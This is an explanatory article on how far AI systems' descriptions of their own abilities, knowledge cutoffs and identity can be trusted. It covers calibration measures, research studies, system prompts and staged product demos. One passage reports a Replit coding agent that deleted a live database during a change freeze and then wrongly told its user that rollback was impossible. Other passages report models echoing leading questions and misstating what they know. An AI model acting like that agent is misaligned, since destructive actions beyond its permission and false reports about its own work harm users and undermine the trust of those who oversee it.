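# How AI systems describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and how far those descriptions can be trusted

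## What it means for a system to describe itself accurately

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions about themselves. If a user asks "What are you good and bad at?", a model might list drafting, summarising and writing code as strengths, and obscure facts, long calculations and recent news as weaknesses. This reply is a self-report, which is anything a model outputs about its own abilities, chances of success, work or certainty. A self-report is accurate if it matches how the model performs. Checking this requires measuring the model's performance and comparing it with the self-report, since fluency is not evidence of accuracy.

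People want a system's description of itself to be accurate for practical reasons. A law firm shopping for software has to decide which jobs to hand over before it has much experience of the product. A user with twenty answers on the screen may have time to check three. A developer who builds an automatic service on top of a model must choose when the service should stop and ask a human, and the model's own estimate of whether it is right may be the only signal available. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that both get 90% of their answers right, only one of which is less confident when it is wrong. Users of that model can use its confidence to find the errors, while users of the other would have to check every answer.

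### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. Developers first give it an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. This stage, pre-training, produces a program that can continue almost any passage but has no particular role. In post-training, developers make it behave like an assistant by showing it examples of good responses and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

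The product a customer uses contains more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The difference matters when a question is about "you", because the word could refer to either the model or the system. The correct answer to "Can you look up today's news?" may be no for the model alone and yes for the product built on it.

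An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, and software that lets it work through many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A coding agent might receive a bug report, read the relevant files, change some of them, run the tests and report that it has finished. It can misjudge its success before it begins, partway through, or at the end.

To find out what a model can do, researchers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers or an automatic way of checking them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns against treating a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. The training text may have included the questions, the answer key may contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the score. A low score on one mathematics benchmark therefore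 does not fully disprove a model's claim to be good at mathematics. Comparing a claim with a test result is safest when both cover the same sort of task under the same conditions.

### Four kinds of self-report

When an AI system is asked "What are you good and bad at?", it gives a general description, which is hard to check because a claim like "good at Python" contains no number. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, address this by asking for rates. They measure how often a model shows a behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back, under many conditions. The conditions might be questions on different academic subjects. They also ask the model to predict the rate for each condition, and compare its predictions with the measured rates.

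The correlation between predicted and measured rates shows whether the model predicts higher rates for the conditions in which the behaviour is more common. The average signed difference shows whether its predictions are too low or too high overall. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero on correlation because it hasn't ranked the subjects. Blandfort and Pawar also estimate the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates. Without that ceiling, a low correlation might mean only that there was little to predict. Even when the predictions match well, it takes a separate test to tell whether the description is specific to this model or would fit any AI assistant.

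A forecast is narrower. It is the probability of success a model gives for one specified task before starting it. It should be compared with the result when the same model attempts the same task, with the same tools and the same limits on time and attempts, regardless of how hard human experts find the task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity being forecast as the probability that an agent built on a given model will succeed at a task, given the information available when someone asks. A single result can almost never show that a forecast was wrong, because a model that correctly gives itself a 70% chance of success should still fail three times in ten. Judging forecasts therefore requires many of them.

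Once work is under way, the model can report on it. Kaddour and colleagues separate estimates made before, during and after a coding task because the evidence differs at each point. At first there is only the task and the existing code, later there is a partial record of the attempt, and finally there is a finished change to the program. Reports on work often combine claims that need different checks. "I fixed the bug and all the tests pass" makes one claim about the tests, which a reader can confirm from a log, and another about the bug, which needs an independent examination of the program. The tests may well pass even though the bug remains, especially if the agent wrote them.

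A model can state its confidence in a single answer, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra; I am 95% sure." Such a statement is checked against whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish stated confidence from token probabilities, the numbers that a model computes internally for each next word or piece of a word. Either can be accurate when the other is not. People using a chat window see only the text, as do many programs that act on a model's output, so they depend on the stated figure. Hedges such as "I think" also convey confidence, but scoring them requires first deciding what number they stand for.

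Deciding whether an answer is right can also take work. A multiple-choice question has a key and code has tests, but a short written answer may be correct in several wordings. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to recognise, for example, that "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are the same answer. An essay or a piece of advice may have no agreed standard of correctness, and the measures below can't be applied until someone sets one.

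### Scoring a stated probability

Forecasts, stated confidence and reports with a percentage all take the same form. Each of N tasks has a stated probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The simplest measure is overconfidence:

Overconfidence = (average of p) − (average of y)

A model that estimates its chance of success at 0.80 on average but succeeds half the time has an overconfidence of 0.30. A negative value means that the model does better than it estimates. This measure can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model solved half its tasks and failed the other half, and had given 0.9 to every task it failed and 0.1 to every task it solved, its overconfidence would be zero.

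Calibration is a stricter standard, because it requires agreement at every level of probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. The same must hold at 0.3, at 0.95 and everywhere else. Since no test has enough tasks to check every possible value, researchers sort the predictions into bands, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

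ECE = sum over bands of (n/N) × |success rate in the band − average p in the band|

Here n is the number of predictions in a band, so bands with more predictions count for more. Zero is the best value. The result depends on where the researcher draws the bands, and a model can reach zero without predicting which tasks it will get right. A model that succeeds 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify the 40% of answers that are wrong.

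That user needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to the tasks that fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of successes above a cut-off against the share of failures above it, for every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the area to radiologists as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. In one of their examples, a single reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. These form 2,958 possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, and the area was 0.893.

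For a model's self-reports the pairs consist of one success and one failure:

AUROC = average over all pairs of: 1 if the success has the higher p, ½ if the two are equal, 0 if the failure has the higher p

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of a model's probabilities, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar distinction, using correlation to measure the pattern across conditions and the signed difference to measure the overall level.

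The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau proposed it for weather forecasts, and in its present yes-or-no form it is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − y)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Always giving 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever happens. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures are twice as large.) He wanted a rule that would not tempt forecasters to put down something other than what they believed, and a little algebra shows why this one works. Suppose that the true chance of success is q and the forecaster gives p. The score to expect is

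q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by giving the true chance. Answering zero or one without being certain worsens the average score.

That last term is also a reason to be careful when comparing Brier scores across different sets of tasks. A model that solves 95% of an easy set and always gives 0.95 scores about 0.05, which looks excellent even though its forecasts don't distinguish the tasks it solves from the ones it fails. A sensible baseline is the score from giving the overall success rate every time. Brier made this comparison for ten rain forecasts. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell them apart would have done best to forecast 30% every time, for a score of 0.21 in today's form. The actual forecasts scored about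 0.10.

### Three invented models

An invented example shows how much the measures can diverge. Models A, B and C attempt the same ten tasks, and each solves six. They differ only in the probabilities of success they give beforehand.

| Model | Stated probabilities | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 on five (solves four), 0.4 on five (solves two) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
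| C | 0.95 on the six it solves, 0.85 on the four it fails | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Model A's squared error is 0.01 on each of its six successes and 0.81 on each of its four failures, for a total of 3.30 and an average of 0.33. Its error would have been lower if it had given 0.5 every time. All 24 pairs of a success and a failure are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Model B is perfectly calibrated because it solves four of the five tasks to which it gave a probability of 0.8 and two of the five to which it gave 0.4. Its ranking is decent but far from perfect. Among the 24 pairs of one success and one failure, the success has the higher probability in 12, the two are equal in 10, and the failure is higher in 2. With half a point for each tie, Model B scores 12 + 5 = 17 out of 24, or about 0.71.

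Model C gives every task it passes a higher probability than any task it fails, so its AUROC is 1. Its probabilities are still poor. It gives 0.85 to four tasks and fails all of them, and its average probability of 0.91 is 0.31 above its success rate. Its ECE also depends on the width of the bands. The table uses bands a tenth wide, which keep 0.85 and 0.95 apart. A single band from 0.8 to 1 would combine them and lower the ECE from 0.37 to 0.31.

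B has the best Brier score of the three, but the choice between B and C depends on how the ratings will be used. If a company accepts without review any work rated above 80%, it will accept all ten of C's pieces, including four that are broken. If the company instead has time to inspect four pieces and starts with the lowest-rated, it will catch all four failures with C. With B, it must pick four of the five tasks rated 0.4, three of which are failures, so it will catch 2.4 failures on average. With A, it can only pick at random and will catch 1.6 on average.

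C's fault is also easier to repair. The Brier score splits into two parts, which *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) calls calibration and refinement. If tasks are grouped by stated probability p, and r is the success rate in each group, the calibration part is the average of (p − r)² and the refinement part is the average of r(1 − r). The refinement part is the score that would remain if each stated probability were replaced with its group's success rate. The calibration and refinement parts are 0.09 and 0.24 for A, 0 and 0.20 for B, and 0.29 and 0 for C. Anyone with a record of C's past results could learn to read 0.95 as "will succeed" and 0.85 as "will fail", as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. The same correction would change A's 0.9 to an accurate 0.6, but the number would still be the same for every task.

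So a self-report can rank tasks well and still give wrong probabilities of success. Real models often resemble C, though they rank tasks much less accurately. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that one model's forecasts on open mathematical problems were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities.

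## Where a model's description of itself comes from

A model's general description of itself, such as "strong at Python, weak on recent news", has several sources, and a reader who knows them can often tell which parts to believe. A language model generates this description as it generates any other text, from patterns it learned in pre-training and assistant training and from the text it is given at that moment. It has no record of its past results to consult. The text it is given starts with the system prompt, in which the provider tells the model what product it is in and how to behave. A list of available tools usually accompanies the system prompt, and the conversation follows.

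### Training text about older systems

Nearly everything a model reads about AI during pre-training describes other systems. Nobody can review or test a model before it exists, so its training text may contain thousands of articles on the ChatGPT of 2023 and nothing on the model itself. The model can still use this text to correctly explain traits that language models share, such as predicting text, sometimes inventing references and having a knowledge cutoff. But the text is a bad source for anything that changes between releases, including the model's own name.

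In December 2026, Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they thought they were (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026). He sent the question without a system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The models could offer several guesses, each with a probability, and the probabilities did not have to add up to one. They correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus for Claude) or their version (such as Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5).

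Variengien also had models estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability and is built by the research group Epoch AI. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Fable is Anthropic's most capable public model and Haiku belongs to its smallest tier. Fable 5.2's measured score is 174, which was a record when *The Epoch Brief* reported it in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

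Two models so far apart should not give much the same figure if each is judging from its own performance, but they might well do so if both rely on the same outdated text. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model that rated itself level with the best systems in year-old articles would therefore place itself about 14 points behind the current leader. OpenAI's o3, which set a record in April 2025, scored 147.

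Variengien then gave the models free access to the web and let them write and run code to test their own abilities. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the change came when a model worked out its knowledge cutoff and concluded that it must be a model released after that date. This helps identify the model but doesn't measure what it can do.

Variengien's explanation is that models learn what they are mainly from outside evidence, such as descriptions of earlier leading models, and much less from their own behaviour. This fits the similar scores and the small effect of self-testing, but the experiment, which he labels "quick experimental results", doesn't establish it. Another possible explanation is that a model judges its skills well but converts them badly into a score, because few people describe abilities in points on Epoch's index.

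*Know Thyself?* (2025), an older study of whether models can recognise their own writing, supports the same conclusion. It found that models tended to attribute high-quality text to GPT or Claude, and occasionally to Gemini. They seemed to be applying a ranking of brands, probably learned from what people write about AI.

Five of the 23 models in The Stochastic Parrot's *The Self-Assessment* (2026) named the wrong company when first asked who made them. The Stochastic Parrot describes itself as machine-run and used a Claude model as judge, so its figures are weak evidence. Still, the error has a plausible cause. The web has many published conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and a model trained on them can learn to introduce itself the same way.

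### Where the model's knowledge stops

Users often want to know how recent a model's information is. Training text is a poor guide here too, because nothing in it marks the last document the model will be trained on. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models can tell where their knowledge ends. They were interested in finance, where anyone who tests a model's forecasting skill on past share prices needs to know whether the outcomes were in its training data.

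The FinDendro benchmark is built from 2,226 dated facts about the United States economy between 1999 and 2026. The facts include monthly figures such as inflation, month-end share prices and the interest-rate decisions of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. One question about each fact lists a few candidate answers. Another lists each candidate twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value", so a single choice records both the model's answer and whether it claims to know it.

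A model can score well on such questions without remembering anything. Repeating the previous month's figure gives the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out when they measured accuracy. They also gave equal weight to rises, cuts and unchanged rates, because a model that always answered "unchanged" would otherwise have been right about most Federal Reserve decisions. With these controls, a model that guesses would score about 27%.

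| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claims to know | Correct where it claims to know | Correct where it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the 1,340 facts that remained after the controls correctly, but claimed to know only about 45% of them. Across all 2,226 facts, its claim rate was half that accuracy figure. The two small Qwen models overstated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while scoring not much better than chance.

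GPT-5 correctly answered 61% of the questions about facts it had denied knowing, so anyone who took its denials literally would have been badly misled. The gap was widest for share prices, where it claimed to know 5% and got 59% right. Some of this underclaiming could be seen as caution, since GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a value. A person who couldn't recite Intel's closing share price for January 2021 might also recognise it among four options, and GPT-5 picked the correct 55.51 after denying that it knew.

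Qian and colleagues dated the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the halfway point between guessing and its own accuracy for 2015 to 2020. They used a similar method to date the end of its claims to knowledge. For GPT-5, both dates were in the third quarter of 2024, matching OpenAI's published cutoff of September 2024. Llama's accuracy dropped to chance after mid-2021, yet it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023. GPT-4o's two dates were one quarter apart, but a different threshold put them six quarters apart, so these dates are approximate. All the models are older or much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and newer ones may have different gaps.

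Some newer models do know less than their published cutoff dates suggest. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, gave models multiple-choice quizzes about events on particular days. Anthropic's published cutoff for Claude Opus 5 is May 2026, but on these quizzes the model seemed to know no more than earlier models with a January cutoff. Shankar also asked models for today's date. Their answers roughly tracked the date at which their measured knowledge ended, as one would expect from a program without a clock. He stresses that all his results are estimates.

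He had to leave recent OpenAI models out of that comparison because OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models, inserts the real date into every request. So even a test with "no system prompt", like Variengien's, can include some text from the provider.

### What assistant training adds

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers as "I". *Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?* summarises Anthropic's account of this step, the Persona Selection Model, published in February 2026. In this account, a model learns to imitate a huge range of people and fictional characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When asked "What are you good at?", the model then gives whatever answer suits that character. Much of the answer may be true, since developers can train the character to name its maker correctly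 and to describe itself as an AI. But the answer may fit AI assistants in general just as well as it fits the model giving it.

The character can have human traits that the program lacks. According to *The Artificial Self*, models readily claim to have made hidden choices or had physical experiences. In a guessing game, for instance, a model may say, as a human player would, that it has thought of a number when it has not stored one anywhere.

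Developers also write down how they want the assistant to speak about itself. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, asks Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, asks the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions.

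Training towards these standards can discourage boasting and false modesty, but it can't give a model the facts it needs to describe itself accurately. A model that followed the Model Spec perfectly would still misjudge its own capabilities if it based its estimate on articles about older systems.

Much of post-training consists of attempting hard problems and receiving a reward for correct solutions, but this may not supply the missing facts. Variengien observes that models have been through millions of these attempts and seem to have no memory of how they did. The training method may explain this. A reward makes the steps that led to a correct solution more likely next time, but it doesn't require the model to get better at stating how often it succeeds. A model could therefore learn to solve a whole class of problems and still describe itself as poor at them.

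Correcting this with examples of good self-descriptions is harder than it looks. A rater can judge whether "I can make mistakes in complex code" sounds suitably modest, but would need the model's current test results to judge whether it is still accurate. A disclaimer that was right for one model can therefore easily be carried over to the next, even if it no longer applies.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about itself

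A provider can fix many of these errors with a few lines in the system prompt, because it writes the prompt when the product is ready. Anthropic publishes the current and past prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) notes with regret that it does not publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

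Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is dated 1 September and gives the prompt in English despite its German title. Anthropic posted a system prompt for Fable 5.2 in November, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026).

The Fable 5.1 prompt begins by identifying the model as Claude Fable 5.1, the newest member of the Claude 5 family, in a tier above Claude Opus. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations can use and which lacks some of Fable's safety measures. The prompt then lists other products, including Claude Code and versions of Claude for Chrome, Excel and PowerPoint. Later, it lists features that users can switch on or off, such as web search, running code and searching past chats. With this information, the model can answer the questions about tier and version that the models in Variengien's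 test failed.

The system prompt contains very little about how well the model performs. It calls Fable 5.1 "the most intelligent generally available model", but that is the seller's description, and a model that repeats it is repeating advertising. The prompt gives no success rates and no list of tasks that Claude does well or badly. If a user asks whether Claude can reconcile two large spreadsheets, Claude can learn from the prompt that a version for Excel exists, but any estimate of how reliably it would do the job has to come from training.

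After the list of products, Anthropic states in the prompt that Claude's product knowledge "ends here", that Claude has no access to documentation and that details may have changed. When users ask about prices, message limits or how to do something in the app, Claude should say it doesn't know and direct them to Anthropic's support site. It should refer users with API questions to the developer documentation. For anything else the prompt doesn't mention, it should suggest Anthropic's website or the copy of Claude inside the product concerned.

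One line allows Claude to search the documentation for Claude Tag, a version of Claude for the messaging service Slack, but the next sentence says Claude has no documentation access. Perhaps the permission applies only when web search is on. A model that reads both lines could reasonably say either that it can look things up or that it can't.

Directing users to a support page is a sensible precaution, since a wrong answer about a price is worse for the user than a referral. The published text shows only what Anthropic asks for, and finding out how often Claude complies would require testing.

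The prompt also gives the end of June 2026 as the end of Claude's reliable knowledge. Claude should answer as a well-informed person would in that month, and suggest a web search where newer information might matter. Given what Shankar found for Opus 5, and Qian and colleagues for Llama, it is safer to treat such a date as the latest the model's knowledge could reach than to assume the model knows everything up to then.

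System prompts can also supply information about events that happened too late to be included in training. Anthropic suspended access to two Claude models in June 2026 because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, describes these events and adds that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Without the notice, the model might have denied that the suspension happened.

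Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the published prompts do not apply to the API, so a company that builds its own service on Claude does not get these corrections and has to write its own description of the model and the product. Without that description, Claude relies on what it learned in training and may get its version wrong, even though the same model gives it correctly in Anthropic's app.

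### Tools the model has and tools it thinks it has

What a model can do for a user depends on its tools as well as its skill. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search or a calendar, with a name and short description for each, and the model writes a request when it needs to use one. "I can check your calendar" is a dependable claim if the calendar tool is on the list and works, but such claims become unreliable when the list doesn't match the product.

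Some products don't show the model all of its tools until it searches for them. A model that sees no calendar tool may then say it can't check a calendar when it can. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 includes an instruction meant to prevent this. Claude must search for a suitable tool before concluding that it lacks access to something, such as the user's location, files or past conversations, and it may deny the ability only if the search finds nothing. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 has no such instruction.

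A false denial can matter a great deal. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. It then told him the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state, but Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

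Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote afterwards that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation and that the company would make it search there. This explanation fits the error, because a deleted database is often gone for good unless someone kept a backup. The agent's answer was a reasonable guess about databases in general, but it was false for Replit's. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have given up on data that he could restore with the product's own tools.

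An accurate system prompt can lead to the opposite error, in which the model claims a feature it doesn't have. The Fable 5.1 prompt lists web search among the features available in Claude's settings, and users can turn it off. If the model answers from this list without checking which tools it has in the current conversation, it may offer a search it can't run.

### The wording of the question

The last input is the conversation itself, including the model's earlier replies. A model may accept a false premise in the user's message. For example, someone who writes "please check the attached contract" may have forgotten to attach it. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic warns Claude of this case and tells it to check whether there is a file. Users can also switch models mid-conversation, so Anthropic tells Claude that earlier messages under another model's name, or with a different knowledge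 cutoff, may be accurate.

The wording of a question can change how much a model claims to know without changing what it knows. GPT-4o claimed to know 20% of the economic facts when Qian and colleagues asked it to recall them, and 33% when they asked it to "predict" the same past values. The same change in wording raised Llama's rate from 48% to 63%.

They then repeated the prediction questions, telling the models to answer as if it were the end of the month before each value. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%. The instruction invited the models to role-play, and someone living in the past would be correct to say "I do not know the outcome." But a reader who saw only the answers would mistake remembered figures for forecasts.

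Researchers can also find errors in a model's self-description without an outside measure of ability, by checking whether the model contradicts itself. In *Line of Duty* (2025), Sahil Kale and Vijaykant Nadadur had models produce examples of tasks they could and could not do, then gave them the same tasks to check whether their responses matched those claims. If a model refuses a task it had called feasible, or completes one it had called impossible, it must have been wrong at least once.

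Even GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two of the strongest models in the study, were often inconsistent. Models were too confident on some kinds of task and too cautious on others. They were weakest in awareness of time and understanding of context. These models are now old, but the method would work on any model.

Models also contradicted themselves about who made them in The Stochastic Parrot's survey. Asked three times, Grok 4.7 named its real maker, xAI, twice and Claude once, while MiniMax M3 gave three different names, all wrong. In the same survey, Mistral Medium 3.5 rated itself 9 out of 10 for holding firm under pressure from a user, but it changed its answer in 17 of 58 cases in the site's tests. Across 21 models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured firmness was 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

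Repeating a question can show that a model is guessing, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified itself as Claude all three times it was asked.

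## What a product demonstration can and cannot show

A product demonstration gives an audience three kinds of evidence: the company's claims about the product, the system's descriptions of itself, and the tasks the system performs. These are easy to confuse, especially when the product can talk, but each needs its own check.

In March 2026, a humanoid robot called Figure 03 appeared at the White House. Figure AI, the Californian start-up that makes it, had introduced it as a machine to help people at home with laundry, cleaning and washing dishes (Education Week, 2026). At the event, the robot introduced itself as "a humanoid built for the United States of America" (Superville, 2026, *Enter Melania Trump, escorted by humanoid robot*). It walked along a red carpet with the First Lady, greeted the guests in eleven languages and walked back. This could have impressed a guest, but it gave no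 evidence that the robot can do housework.

The company usually decides what the audience will see, and it has several ways to prepare. Each can change all three kinds of evidence.

| Method | Company's claims | System's words about itself | Tasks the system performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | Staff write these in advance anyway | The audience hears the writers' opinion of the system | The system may follow fixed steps that would fail if anything changed |
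| Leading questions | A friendly host invites a broad claim | The answer may follow the slant of the question | The request may contain part of the solution |
| Rehearsal | Staff learn which claims the event will seem to support | Staff learn which questions get good answers | Staff find the tasks that fail and drop them |
| Choice of tasks | A few examples stand in for a broad claim | Questions about weak areas never come up | The success rate on stage exceeds the rate in ordinary use |
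| Editing | Qualifications move to the small print | The best of several answers survives | Failures, retries, delays and hints disappear |

Most of the preparation behind a product demonstration is ordinary, since companies want to show their products at their best. A rehearsed demonstration of a real ability is still evidence of that ability. But the audience can rarely tell how much preparation there was, and it often can't read the system prompt either.

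### Self-descriptions given to reporters

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* (Liedtke, 2023) describes an Associated Press reporter's several hours of conversation with Bard. Asked how it compared with its rival, Bard answered, "I would say that I am on par with ChatGPT."

That claim doesn't specify a task or a measure, so nothing in the session could confirm or refute it. Liedtke did catch several mistakes. Bard wrongly stated that his degree was from Berkeley, when it was from San Jose State, and that he began his career at *The Wall Street Journal*. It also wrote three drafts of a story about Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. In one of them, the jury convicted her on every charge, when it had convicted her on four. ChatGPT also made many errors, so these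 don't show that Bard was worse.

Google had programmed Bard to warn users about mistakes, and at one point it said, "I am still under development, and I am not perfect." The warning was accurate, but it would apply to any chatbot and didn't help Liedtke find the errors. Someone who didn't know where he had studied would have had no more reason to doubt the claim about Berkeley than the rest of the biography. Bard also claimed to have been listening to an album by the band Wet Leg "a lot lately", which a chatbot can't do. Liedtke chose the questions himself, and some of these mistakes might never have come up in a demonstration that Google had planned.

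In July 2023, nine humanoid robots took questions from reporters in Geneva at the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. According to the shot list in the United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), the moderator said the aim was to show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of robotics. Desdemona, a robot with a rock-star persona, said, "I don't believe in limitations, only opportunities."

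Other robots made claims that could be proved false. The Independent's *Robots take questions at Geneva press conference* records that Grace, a health-care robot, said it would not replace any existing jobs. When a reporter asked whether it was sure, Grace answered, "Yes, I am sure". Grace had no basis for certainty, however good it is at health care, because employers will decide whether robots replace workers.

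The most widely reported answer came from Sophia, a robot built by Hanson Robotics. Asked about robots as government leaders, it claimed that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently and effectively than humans, without the same biases. A human on the panel objected that all of Sophia's data comes from people and would contain some of their biases. Sophia replied that humans and AI working together "can create an effective synergy". It changed its answer after a single objection, and neither answer was based on anything the robot had done.

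In Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023), the technology journalist John Breeden thought the wording of the question had biased the first answer, since chatbots tend to produce what a user seems to want to hear. He noted that the reporter had ended the question with "especially considering the numerous and disastrous decisions made by our human leaders." Breeden contrasted this with a neutral question to another robot, Ameca, about whether people should be excited or scared by AI. Ameca answered that it depended on how people used the technology. The two questions were on different subjects and were put to different robots, so the comparison illustrates Breeden's explanation without testing it.

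It is unclear how much of the event was scripted. *Working together for a better AI future*, published by the organiser, ITU, calls the questions and answers "spontaneous, unscripted". But the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSAT as *UN tech agency rolls out human-looking robots for questions* (2023), noted that the organisers did not specify how far the answers were scripted or programmed. It added that some of the robots can give preprogrammed responses, and that Sophia sometimes uses lines from a team of writers at Hanson Robotics.

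Both accounts could be partly right, because a robot can select its own replies from lines that someone wrote for it. Sophia's change of position suggests that it was responding to the objection, but it doesn't show whether a person or a language model composed either sentence. Neither source would provide a measurement of Sophia's ability to lead, because a writer's lines would express Hanson Robotics' opinion of robots, and a language model's would be a plausible continuation of a loaded question.

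A leading question can also produce harsh self-criticism. In September 2026 Thompson (2026), in *Google AI turns on its maker in a brutally candid interview*, started from the view that Google's AI was "the dumbest model I have ever tried to engage with", and the model gave an unsparing account of its faults. A model that agrees with a frustrated user is being led in the same way as a robot that agrees with a reporter who is tired of politicians. Its list of faults needs just as much checking, even though readers may find it more believable than a boast because it goes against the maker's interest.

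### Help that the audience did not see

Witnesses at a live demonstration may be wrong about what performed the task, even though a demonstration seems harder to fake than a self-description. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus robots served drinks, posed for photographs and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. According to Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised of the robot, "Whatever you can think of, it will do."

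*Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that humans were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised. One guest learned this by asking the robot serving at the bar, which replied that a human was assisting it and that it was "not yet fully autonomous". This answer was a better guide than either the claim or the performance, but it may not have been a self-report, because a remote operator could have been speaking through the robot.

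Editing made Google's December 2023 video *Hands on with Gemini* misleading. In it, a person appeared to talk to Google's new Gemini model and show it objects, while the model watched and answered aloud. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage, rather than speech and video.

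Some of the typed prompts also contained help that viewers did not see. In the video, the person squeezes a rubber duck and Gemini works out what it is made of. The model had first received a still picture of the duck, then a written message explaining that it squeaks when squeezed. In another scene, Gemini seems to invent a geography game after seeing a map. Google's staff had written the rules of the game into the prompt, with examples of a right and a wrong guess. Gemini then produced the clues and judged which country the person was pointing at.

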